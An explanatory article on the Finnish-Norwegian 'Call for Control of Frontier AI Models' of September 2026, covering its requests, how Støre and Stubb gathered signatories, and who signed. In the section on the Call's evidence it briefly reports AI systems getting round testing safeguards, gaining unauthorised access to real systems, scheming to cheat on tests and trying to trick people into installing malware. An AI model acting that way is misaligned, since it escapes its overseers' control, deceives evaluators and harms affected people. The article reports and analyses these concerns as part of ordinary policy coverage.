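# Signatories to the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, September 2026

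## What did the signatories put their names to?

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (the Call) is a joint political statement that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published on 21 September 2026. On that day it carried 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. The leaders want the most advanced AI systems to stay under human control, and they make one request each to AI companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to UN member states. News reports usually call the people on the list signatories, though the Call is not a treaty and uses the word "endorsement".

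Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, do research and much else, whereas older AI systems typically did one job, such as recognising faces. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI are among the leading developers. As the technology improves, a frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one. Some policy writers have tried to set a numerical threshold. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* put it at 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations used to develop a model. It treated anything above that as unknown territory, and recommended raising the threshold once people had come to consider such models safe. The Call gives no threshold or definition, so it is unclear exactly which models it covers.

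Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers speak at the General Assembly in New York during the UN high-level week each September. *From global challenges to collective action* (United Nations, 2026) called the week the largest annual gathering in global diplomacy and dated it to 21–25 September. The United Nations' *General Assembly High-level Week 2026* gives 18–28 September. The main event is the general debate, a series of speeches that the United Nations calendar scheduled to open on Tuesday 22 September. Støre and Stubb published the day before, on Monday.

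The launch was timed to collect as much support as possible while so many leaders were in one city, according to *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), a report by the Norwegian technology site Digi.no. AI was already high on the agenda, which De Ruiter (2026), in *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*, attributed to incidents in which the technology escaped human control and to warnings from company insiders. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global framework for managing AI risks on the first day of the debate. The Security Council had a session on AI planned for the next day. Five days before the launch, Støre had argued for action in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), saying that governments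 would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made.

### From the benefits to the principle

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, opens by saying that AI can improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. It then says that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks to safety and security "if not appropriately managed". Nothing in the text amounts to a ban, and the leaders do not describe disaster as inevitable.

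The signatories then give two pieces of evidence, both in general terms. The first is that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Testing safeguards are limits that developers set to keep a model's actions inside the test, and vulnerabilities are weak points in software that an intruder can use. The signatories name no company, model or date. American state lawmakers had given a similar description on 3 September in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Both statements probably refer to much the same incidents.

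The second piece of evidence is that "leading scientists and executives" warn that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. Again there are no names, but many such people had given warnings over the summer. In July, staff from several rival AI companies issued a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). They singled out the danger of AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can follow. By September, some of the chief executives had gone further. Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas (2026) reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, that top executives at several of the largest AI companies wanted development to slow down.

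The Call warns about the speed of AI development but contains no request to slow it. In the launch material, Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing development, and favoured cooperation. Støre leaned slightly towards slowing down. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, quotes him as wanting the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The text the 22 leaders endorsed does not include this point.

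After presenting the evidence, the signatories write that industry, governments and society "must act now" and should do so without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They then state the principle on which the rest depends, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In ordinary usage, direction means that people set the aims, oversight that they can see what a system is doing, and control that they can correct or stop it. The Call defines none of the three words and gives no test for when a system is no longer under human control. It also requires people to develop and use AI in line with international law, without saying which parts.

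Before making their requests, the leaders "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on managing the risks of frontier technologies, but do not list them. Summit texts often contain such a sentence. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 AI summit likewise welcomed "relevant international efforts", as Computer Weekly reported. The vague wording lets leaders endorse the text without choosing among competing projects.

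### The three requests

The signatories ask AI companies to develop transparent safety protocols. A safety protocol is a developer's procedure for finding and limiting a model's dangers, and a transparent one is open to outside scrutiny. They want the protocols to include mandatory testing before a company releases a model, and independent evaluation by qualified people who have "sufficient access" to judge the risks. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product learns much less than one who can study the model before the developer adds protections. The text leaves open how much access is sufficient and who counts as qualified.

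"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call, but the request is addressed to companies, and a company can make a test mandatory only for itself. Only a legislature or regulator could bind every developer, yet the request to governments doesn't mention a testing law. One leader could therefore endorse the sentence as a call for strict company rules and another as a call for legislation. The Call asks for "pre-deployment" testing, but a company may train a powerful model and use it internally for a long time before any release, and the Call makes no separate request about that period. Where an AI system got round testing safeguards, the incident happened during testing, so a duty to test before release would not by itself have prevented it.

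**Governments and regional organisations.** The second request is that governments and bodies such as the European Union "further develop and coordinate" common standards, so that developers do not face different ideas of safety in different countries, and that they be more open with one another, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. If an AI system breaks into a company's network in one country, for example, authorities elsewhere would hear of it and could check their own systems.

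The Call says "further" because this work had already begun. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test AI models. A UK government press release from the time describes plans to share information on the models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". So on incident reports, the Call asks for more of what governments had already promised.

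The last part of the request is that countries outside that circle, in every region, should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN's department for economic and social affairs, cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives. Only seven countries, all of them developed, took part in every one. A government with no experts of its own has to accept a developer's word that a model is safe, or rely on another state's judgement.

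**UN member states.** The third request, which drew most of the attention, is for member states to "build on existing international mechanisms" and "explore creating an international institution". The Call doesn't name these mechanisms, but two new UN bodies are obvious candidates. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Stack reported that its 40 experts convened in February 2026 to give national policymakers evidence on possible regulation. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. The institution in the Call would do more than provide discussion and evidence, which is what these two bodies do.

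It would set standards and "enable verification", which means making it possible to check whether developers or states are keeping their commitments. "Enable" could describe a body with its own inspectors or one that only supplies methods for others to use.

Its remaining task would be to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that is meant to trigger a response once reached. An example might be the ability to design a more powerful successor with no human help. Unlike the 10^25 FLOP line, a capability threshold depends on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it, so someone has to test for it. The Call's response is a meeting of states, but it does not specify who would set the thresholds or what the states would do once they had met.

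OpenAI had asked for more than this earlier in the year. In a blog post that Gizmodo covered, the company called for an international organisation that would let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Støre's own model was nuclear control. In an interview with the Norwegian news agency NTB, carried by Digi.no, Støre recalled that the danger of atomic weapons had led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with its safety routines and control mechanisms. The comparison helps show where Støre would like to end up, but it goes too far as a description of the Call, because the IAEA's inspections rest on agreements that bind states and the Call asks states only to look into the idea.

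### What an endorsement commits a leader to

The Call is a political statement that creates no legal duties for the leaders who endorsed it or the companies it addresses. It has no deadline or budget, sets up no office to follow progress, and does not need to be ratified by any parliament. If a government endorsed it and then did nothing, its opponents could cite the text against it. A closing line keeps the Call open to leaders of other countries.

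The initiators also did not say who would carry the work forward. When NTB asked, Støre said it might happen within the UN or more regionally, and that time would tell. He also mentioned that the G7, a group of large advanced economies then led by France, was working on ideas. According to Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas, NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more bluntly what an appeal changes. Micaelsen partly accepted the doubt behind the question, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had, since a few companies in a few countries lead the research.

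AI diplomacy normally produces statements without legal force. A 2025 report by the news agency UNB noted that the summits in Britain, South Korea and France had led only to non-binding pledges. But the Call is undemanding about time even for a political appeal. It asks for action "now" but sets no deadlines. UN Secretary-General Guterres was more demanding two months later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, when he urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

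### How the headlines differed from the text

Several news summaries made the Call sound firmer than it is. The news agency AFP, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), wrote that leaders had "urged binding safety measures". The Call does not use the word "binding". It does use "mandatory", which partly justifies AFP's wording, because a test required by law is a binding measure and the leaders may well have had such laws in mind. But they did not ask for a law, and a reader could easily think the Call itself was binding.

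Press reports also made the proposed institution sound more powerful than it does in the text. The headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) continued with "seek UN-backed body to set safety standards". The Call is addressed to UN member states, but it does not place the institution under the UN, and Støre had left that open. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the paper suggested a "global supervisory regime". Supervision implies a power to watch over companies or states and correct them, but the text proposes only to explore standards, verification and meetings.

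Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, is more accurate, describing the new body as a possibility that states should consider, but still slightly overstates the details. Stanciuc calls the three requests "requirements" and says the institution would "verify compliance" and act on "agreed-upon thresholds". The Call has no rules yet that anyone could comply with, and no process for agreeing on thresholds.

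Some of the exaggeration of what the call says began with its initiators. In the Finnish press release, Stubb encouraged UN member states to act to give the world international bodies able to set standards and follow their verification, leaving out the call's qualifier "explore". Støre told NTB that companies must be able to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm, but the call's request to companies has no provision for stopping anything.

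In the English text, states come together for discussion when AI capabilities cross the thresholds. Stubb's statement in the President of the Republic of Finland release supports this reading, since he described bodies that would convene states when AI performance passes certain thresholds. NTB's fact box, which NRK printed with its report, changed the meaning by describing an institution that could summon states that cross the limits set, which would amount to calling offending governments to account.

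## How was the list of signatories put together?

Støre and Stubb gathered the 22 names in about eight days, mostly by phone call and text message. The idea came up at a dinner in northern Finland around 13 September, and the list went public on 21 September. Most public information about the days in between comes from interviews with Støre, so much more is known about the Norwegian side than the Finnish one. For many of the signatories, it is unclear who approached them or when.

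### The warnings of early September

The immediate cause was a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. In the week of 7 September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that "we" really do believe AI could kill every human being. Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. On 16 September Digi.no published a report about the post from the news agency NTB. The report added that over 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow AI development. The heads of three companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, had also given warnings. The three were rivals, but Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas reported that Altman fully supported Amodei.

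Støre told NTB it was very thought-provoking that the leaders of the three largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms. He based his comparison with arms makers on this. The press release from the President of the Republic of Finland gives the same background. It also cites UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks to humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises.

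Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, gave a less flattering explanation in an interview for *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026). He thought politicians needed to show they were dealing with the situation, while knowing they had no power over American companies. Both explanations could be true. There was public pressure by then, and on 16 September the campaign group PauseAI UK held what it called an emergency protest outside Downing Street in London.

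### The dinner in Rovaniemi

The leaders came to Rovaniemi, a Finnish city near the Arctic Circle, to discuss Arctic security, not AI. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, had invited a group of European leaders to the talks on 13 and 14 September, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Støre heads to Rovaniemi for Arctic security talks*. It was the third year in a row that he had hosted such a meeting. Norway is outside the EU, and Støre was not among the leaders originally expected.

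According to Digi.no's launch-day report, also by NTB, the joint appeal began at a dinner there, where Støre and Stubb agreed to front it. It is unclear whether Støre, Stubb or another guest raised the idea. NTB said the dinner was "a week ago". Norwegian state secretary Bhanuja Rasiah had told Nilsen that Støre would attend on Sunday 13 September, so the dinner was probably that evening.

Some of the other guests were among the first to sign, but others were not. *Huippukokous alkoi Arktikumissa, valtioiden johtajat ovat saapuneet paikalle* (Niemi, 2026) listed the participants on the Monday. They included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mette Frederiksen of Denmark and Kristen Michal of Estonia, who were all on the launch list a week later. President Gitanas Nausėda of Lithuania and President Nicușor Dan of Romania were also in Rovaniemi, but neither was on the list. France, represented by Foreign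 Minister Jean-Noël Barrot in place of President Emmanuel Macron, endorsed the Call only after the launch. These three governments may have said no, asked for more time or never received a request.

Latvia is unusual because Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs went to Rovaniemi, but President Edgars Rinkēvičs is on the list. So even though Latvia had a leader at the summit, someone had to arrange or confirm its signature elsewhere. Stubb, as a fellow president, would have been a natural person to contact Rinkēvičs, though there is no evidence that he did.

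The reports from Rovaniemi account for six of the 22 signatories, including Støre, Stubb and Orpo. Støre and Stubb had to find most of the others in the following week.

### A week of telephone calls

Støre did not make the plan public at first. On Tuesday 15 September he spoke at his Labour Party's congress about AI in schools and whether children would let the technology think for them. In NTB's interview, published early the next morning, he said he was in close contact with colleagues in other countries about how to respond politically and was prepared to raise the matter at the UN General Assembly. If NTB's later account of the dinner is right, he and Stubb had already settled on an appeal, although the interview alone suggests he was still sounding people out.

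NTB described the week as one of hectic phone calls to countries in the "east, west, south and north". Støre also spoke to Guterres, apparently on 18 or 19 September. Støre said that Guterres had welcomed the initiative and would probably make AI a main point of his speech to the General Assembly. Guterres did raise AI on the first day of the debate, but he had his own interest in the subject, so this is weak evidence that Støre influenced him.

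Recruitment outside Europe is the least documented. By launch day, NTB had named Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose leaders had signed. Bahrain and Kazakhstan were also on the list. No source records who contacted these governments, whether they joined after one phone call or after negotiations, or whether any of them recruited a neighbour. Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, which would fit an approach from one foreign ministry to another, but that is a guess. It is also unknown which governments, if any, declined.

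It is also unclear who drafted the text. The Finnish release credits Stubb and Støre with making the appeal, which is how governments usually describe a document that officials have written for their leaders. NRK linked to a copy on the Norwegian government's website with a file name ending in "final", so there were presumably earlier drafts. There is no public record of what changed between drafts or whether any signatory asked for amendments, though there can't have been much time for them. The Call is short and non-binding, and governments can usually approve such texts quickly, which probably helped the initiators collect so many names in a week.

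### Carney and the road through Ottawa

The best-documented recruit is Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada. The Wall Street Journal article by Zeff and colleagues, published on 23 September, opens with Støre texting Carney in the hope that he would join the plan. Støre says Carney answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The article doesn't date the exchange, but Støre spoke to the newspaper from Ottawa after a day of meetings with Carney, and the two met on Sunday 20 September. Since Støre describes an exchange of texts, Carney most likely agreed before Støre landed in Ottawa.

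Carney was already working on the subject, which makes the speed easier to understand. He had proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. Around the time of Støre's message, he was also discussing AI regulation with Macron on St. Pierre and Miquelon, a small French archipelago off Newfoundland. Macron's government was meanwhile pressing the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. Carney's proposed body somewhat resembles the international institution in the Call, but there is no evidence that either led to the other. It is also unclear whether Carney used the meeting to ask Macron to endorse the Call. Zeff and colleagues report that the two leaders discussed AI regulation in general.

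Carney's support probably mattered more to Støre than one extra name would have, because Canada belongs to the G7 and Norway and Finland do not. Støre pointed out to NTB that any G7 agreement would include the United States. Carney was also already talking to the president of France, which was chairing the group.

The Canadian sources describe a much broader visit than the recruiting trip suggested by NTB, which wrote that Støre was travelling to Canada for talks with Carney on the AI initiative. *Carney welcomes Norwegian PM to Ottawa to discuss Arctic security, energy* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that Carney wanted deeper defence ties and investment from Norway's oil-funded sovereign wealth fund. *Carney touts ‘right partnerships’ in Arctic* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that, at their news conference, Carney presented relationships such as the one with Norway as part of the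 answer to renewed threats from Russia.

The official summary in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway* (2026) is about collective security, economic growth and northern and Indigenous communities. Elicksen (2026), under the same title, reprinted a passage that mentions emerging technologies only at the end of a list that starts with the Arctic, defence, critical minerals and energy. Støre and Carney may well have spent a good part of the day on AI, but there were enough other reasons for the trip that it doesn't show how hard Støre had to work for Carney's support.

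Zeff and colleagues describe the wider movement as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. That fits the opening of the story, with its texts between Canada, France and Norway, but it fits the launch list less well. The list included Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and two Gulf states, but not France.

### Was the Call "Finland-led"?

The Call could understandably get the label "Finland-led". Finland's president published the text and the launch list in English on the presidential website, where foreign journalists could easily find them. The idea also came up at a meeting in Finland that the country's prime minister hosted, and Finland is the only country with two names on the list.

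The Finnish president's office named Stubb and Støre together in the headline and first sentence of its release, rather than claiming the initiative for Finland. The list on the same website starts with Støre, Stubb and Orpo. The other signatories follow in alphabetical order of country, except for South Africa, which comes just after Spain. Somebody therefore put the Norwegian and Finnish names at the top on purpose. Alphabetical order would have put Finland before Norway, and diplomatic protocol normally ranks a head of state such as Stubb above a head of government such as Støre. Putting Støre first goes against both conventions, which suggests that the initiators regarded him as the lead name, or at least that the Finns were happy to let him go first.

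Norwegian media gave Støre greater prominence. NTB's launch story in Digi.no credited Norway with taking the initiative in its headline, but gave Støre and Stubb equal credit in its first sentence. Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas, working from a press release by the Norwegian prime minister's office, wrote that Støre was acting together with Finland's president. By 28 September Eriksen was simply calling it Støre's appeal. National media tend to put their own leader first, so the headlines are weaker evidence than the order of the list.

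In Norwegian time, NTB published its story at 17:41, NRK published its own at 17:49, and the Finnish president's office posted the text at 17:54. All three appeared within 13 minutes, which indicates a coordinated release but does not show how the list was put together.

The Dutch government became the third to publish the text when it put it on its website on 22 September. Stanciuc, writing for The Next Web that day, attributed the statement's release to the Dutch government. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, was one of the signatories, but there is no sign that he started the initiative. A reporter who found the Call on a government's website could easily assume that government had started it.

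"Norwegian-Finnish" is the more accurate label. Støre looks like the more active recruiter, since he texted Carney, spoke to Guterres and went to Ottawa. But he described these contacts to reporters himself, and there is no comparable account of Stubb's week, so Stubb may have made just as many calls. Stubb certainly did more than sign, since he agreed at the start to front the appeal and his office published it. On the evening of the launch, the CNN host Fareed Zakaria interviewed both leaders at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*A Conversation With Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway*, 2026).

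## Who signed on 21 September 2026, and in what capacity?

The 22 signatories at launch were six presidents of countries, twelve heads of government, three foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission. The launch list gives an office for every name, so they endorsed the Call as office-holders rather than as private individuals. Finland and Norway, which initiated the Call, published the same names and offices. Finland's list is on the website of the President of the Republic, and Revheim-Rafaelsen and Aas printed the list from the Norwegian prime minister's office on launch day.

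| Name | Office | Country or body |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Stubb | President | Finland |
| Kassym-Jomart Tokayev | President | Kazakhstan |
| William Ruto | President | Kenya |
| Edgars Rinkēvičs | President | Latvia |
| Maia Sandu | President | Moldova |
| Cyril Ramaphosa | President | South Africa |
| Anthony Albanese | Prime Minister | Australia |
| Mark Carney | Prime Minister | Canada |
| Mette Frederiksen | Prime Minister | Denmark |
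| Kristen Michal | Prime Minister | Estonia |
| Petteri Orpo | Prime Minister | Finland |
| Friedrich Merz | Federal Chancellor | Germany |
| Kristrún Frostadóttir | Prime Minister | Iceland |
| Micheál Martin | Prime Minister | Ireland |
| Rob Jetten | Prime Minister | Netherlands |
| Jonas Gahr Støre | Prime Minister | Norway |
| Lawrence Wong | Prime Minister | Singapore |
| Pedro Sánchez | Prime Minister | Spain |
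| Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani | Minister of Foreign Affairs | Bahrain |
| Hakan Fidan | Minister of Foreign Affairs | Türkiye |
| Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs | United Arab Emirates |
| Ursula von der Leyen | President | European Commission |

Eighteen of the 22 signatories were heads of state or government. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an AFP report in the German newspaper taz, correctly gives the number as Merz and 17 others. Reich (2026), in *Staatschefs fordern eine strenge Kontrolle von KI* for the Swiss news site watson, wrote of 22 heads of state and government, wrongly including three foreign ministers and the Commission. Stanciuc used the safer phrase "leaders and ministers".

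The six presidents have very different amounts of power at home. Ruto and Ramaphosa each lead both the state and the government. Tokayev has a prime minister, but the presidency dominates Kazakh politics. In Latvia and Moldova a prime minister and cabinet run domestic policy, which would include any rules for AI companies, while the president represents the country abroad. Latvia's parliament chooses the president, so Rinkēvičs probably has the least influence of the six over his government's actions. He knows diplomacy well, though, because he was foreign minister for nearly twelve years before becoming president.

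The twelve heads of government are easier to compare because they all run a cabinet. Six govern monarchies (Australia, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain), where the king stays out of political appeals like this one.

The Call has no provision for a change of leader. A treaty binds a state whoever governs it, but a political endorsement tends to weaken when the person who gave it leaves office. A successor could confirm, ignore or disown the endorsement without breaking any rule.

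### Why Finland has two names

Under Finland's constitution, the president directs foreign policy in cooperation with the government. The government prepares Finland's positions on EU matters, and the prime minister represents the country in the European Council, where EU leaders meet. The government is also mainly responsible for domestic legislation.

The Call covers matters that fall to both Stubb and Orpo. Its request for a possible international institution is addressed to UN member states, which makes it a foreign policy matter and so part of Stubb's field. Its request for common standards is addressed to governments and regional organisations such as the EU, where Orpo has the larger role. If only Stubb had signed, readers might have wondered whether the Finnish government agreed.

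The Finnish-language press release from the President of the Republic of Finland names the two separately but gives no reason, so the constitutional explanation is an inference, though a fairly strong one. A simpler explanation, compatible with the first, is that Orpo hosted the meeting in Rovaniemi where the idea came up, and leaving him out would have been odd.

The signatures of both Finland's president, Stubb, and its prime minister, Orpo, are more likely to show agreement than rivalry, and the second gives Finland no extra weight as a country. For years the president and prime minister both went to EU summits, and Finns called the resulting quarrel over who should represent them the "plate dispute", after the extra place at the dinner table. A constitutional amendment settled the matter in the prime minister's favour in 2012. Stubb has held both offices, as prime minister in 2014–15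 and as president since 2024, and he and Orpo come from the same party, the centre-right National Coalition.

### Does a foreign minister's name carry the same weight?

In international law, a foreign minister's signature counts almost as much as that of a head of state or government. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out how states make treaties, allows all three to act for their state in making a treaty without showing written authority, which a minister of education or technology would normally need.

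Even a foreign minister's spoken statement can bind a country. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway later occupied part of the island's east coast. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled that Ihlen's statement was binding on Norway.

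This equality matters less for a non-binding text like the Call, because its signatures show political backing, and a leader can usually offer more of that than a foreign minister. A prime minister can settle disagreements between the ministries for industry, justice and defence, which all have an interest in frontier AI. A foreign minister can promise to support an international institution in negotiations, but has little control over how domestic regulators treat AI companies. A leader who signs in person is also easier to hold to the Call later, in parliament or at a press conference.

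For the three ministers on the launch list, the difference between a minister's signature and a leader's is probably small. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, heads both the state and the government and appoints the ministers. Fidan ran the country's intelligence service for more than a decade before becoming foreign minister, and is unlikely to have endorsed a statement on AI and security that Erdoğan opposed. Sheikh Abdullah is a deputy prime minister and the brother of the Emirates' president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, so he is close to being a leader in his own right. Al Zayani holds no second post, but he spent nine years as secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the regional organisation of six Arab monarchies, and serves a government in which the king makes the final decisions on foreign policy.

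So all three names very likely represent government policy, but they are weaker evidence that the appeal is a priority. A president who leaves the signing to the foreign minister may fully agree with the appeal and still not think it worth signing personally. The initiators did not distinguish between presidents and foreign ministers, since the Finnish release counts everyone on the list as a leader.

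### What von der Leyen's name means for the EU

Von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission, which the list places alphabetically among the countries, between Estonia and Germany. The headline of Stanciuc's article credited the Call to a number of countries "and the EU", although the text correctly named the Commission. The two are easy to confuse because the Commission often speaks for the Union.

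Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, the Commission represents the Union externally, except in the common foreign and security policy and in other cases that the treaties provide for. Two officials represent the Union in foreign and security policy, and neither was on the launch list: the president of the European Council, at the level of leaders (Article 15), and the High Representative, in effect the EU's foreign minister (Article 27).

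Frontier AI falls only partly within the Commission's field. Testing, technical standards and incident reports belong to EU single-market regulation, where the Commission has clear standing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, under the Commission's supervision. Two of the Call's requests are therefore already EU law in some form. Von der Leyen also has a power that no national leader on the list has, because the Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation. She could start the process of turning more of the Call into binding rules for 27 countries, though the member states and the European Parliament would have to agree.

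The proposal that states meet when AI crosses a capability threshold is closer to diplomacy and security, so her signature is weaker evidence of the EU's position on it. National security also remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4 of the same treaty.

Her signature does not commit the member states. Representing the Union means presenting its position abroad, but the treaties leave deciding that position largely to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. The EU's Court of Justice drew this distinction in 2016, when it annulled the Commission's decision to sign a document with Switzerland on Swiss payments to newer EU members. The judges held that assessing whether the document served the Union's interests was policymaking, so the Commission needed the Council's approval even though the document had no legal force.

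It is debatable whether that ruling applies to a text like the Call. The Swiss document was negotiated with another state and dealt with money, whereas von der Leyen signed a general appeal that contains no commitments on anyone's behalf. Commission presidents often support appeals and declarations. But the case shows why "the EU signed" is too strong. The requirements for a formal international agreement are stricter still. Under Article 218 of the EU's other main treaty, the Council must authorise the talks and conclude the agreement, and in many cases the Parliament must consent.

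Eight of the 27 EU member states were listed in their own right: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Listing them separately would have been unnecessary if von der Leyen's signature had covered the whole Union. Together they have about 170 million inhabitants, 38 percent of the EU's population. An ordinary Council decision requires the support of at least 15 states with at least 65 percent of the population, and most foreign policy decisions require the agreement of all 27. The eight therefore could not have made the Call EU policy by themselves, and the other 19 governments were free to disagree with it.

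The Call asks regional organisations such as the EU, among others, to coordinate standards and share incident reports. Its request to explore an international institution is addressed to UN member states, so it does not include the EU. The EU can speak and present proposals at the General Assembly but cannot vote, so any votes for a new UN institution would have to come from national governments.

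### The regional and political spread

Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe. Five are in Asia, counting Türkiye and Kazakhstan, which both have some European territory. The other three in Asia are Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa are the only two of Africa's 54 countries on the list. The remaining two countries are Canada and Australia. No Latin American or Caribbean country was on the list.

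The 20 countries make up about a tenth of the UN's 193 member states and have roughly 490 million inhabitants, or 6 percent of the world's population. Half have fewer than ten million people. The five Nordic and three Baltic countries, which include the initiators and cooperate regularly as a group, were all on the list except Sweden and Lithuania.

Støre and Stubb recruited signatories in a hurry, so the list probably reflects their existing contacts to some extent. That would help explain the gap in Latin America. Lack of interest is not a convincing explanation, since Brazil and Chile both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

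The launch list overlaps with the main international groups as follows.

| Group | Countries on the launch list | Share |
|---|---|---|
| G7, large advanced economies | Canada, Germany | 2 of 7 |
| G20, major economies | Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye | 5 of 19 |
| NATO, the Western military alliance | Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Türkiye | 11 of 32 |
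| UN Security Council in 2026 | Bahrain, Denmark, Latvia | 3 of 15 |
| Signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration | Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 10 of 28 |
| Founders of the international network of AI safety institutes | Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore | 4 of 9 |

The shares count only countries, so they exclude the EU. The EU takes part in G7 meetings, is a full member of the G20, signed the Bletchley Declaration and helped found the network of institutes, so von der Leyen's signature gives the call another link to each of these.

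Few large economies signed the Call. Germany was by far the largest that did, and it and Canada were the only G7 members on the list. The five G20 members came from five different continents, if Türkiye counts as Asian. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto its resolutions, was on the launch list. Three of the ten elected members were, and two of those, Bahrain and Latvia, had taken their seats in January. Their place on the Council would have made them useful supporters because it was due to discuss AI that week, but there is no evidence that Støre and Stubb chose them for that reason.

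More surprisingly, only ten of the 20 countries had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the first big statement on frontier AI. The ten that had not were Norway and Finland themselves, along with Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova and South Africa. The Call therefore reached beyond the original circle of AI summit countries. Several of the newcomers are too small to build much testing capacity of their own, so they have the most to gain from the Call's promise of access to expertise and trusted evaluations.

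The signatories Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU were among the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes. Their officials already knew what testing a frontier model involves and how much depends on the developer's cooperation.

The Emirates have a different kind of stake, since their government has money in the industry for which it requested more outside scrutiny. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has released its own family of language models, called Falcon, and MGX, an investment company backed by the emirate, was among the first funders of Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in 2025. The government may want safer products to invest in, or a say when others write the rules. The text is also mild enough that it would hardly have deterred an investor.

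#### Parties and political systems

The heads of government come from several political camps. Five are social democrats: Støre, Frederiksen, Albanese, Sánchez and Frostadóttir. Merz and Orpo are conservatives. Carney, Michal and Jetten lead liberal parties, and Martin's party, Fianna Fáil, sits with the liberals in the European Parliament. Wong leads the People's Action Party, which has governed Singapore since before independence. Concern about frontier AI had become respectable on both the left and the right, at least in these countries.

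The list also includes both democracies and countries with other systems of government. Hereditary rulers hold the decisive power in Bahrain and the Emirates, and Kazakhstan has never had a presidential election that international observers judged fully free and fair. Kazakhstan also belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, while South Africa and the Emirates belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The list is not a Western bloc, but it leans towards the West, since more than half of the 20 countries are in NATO.

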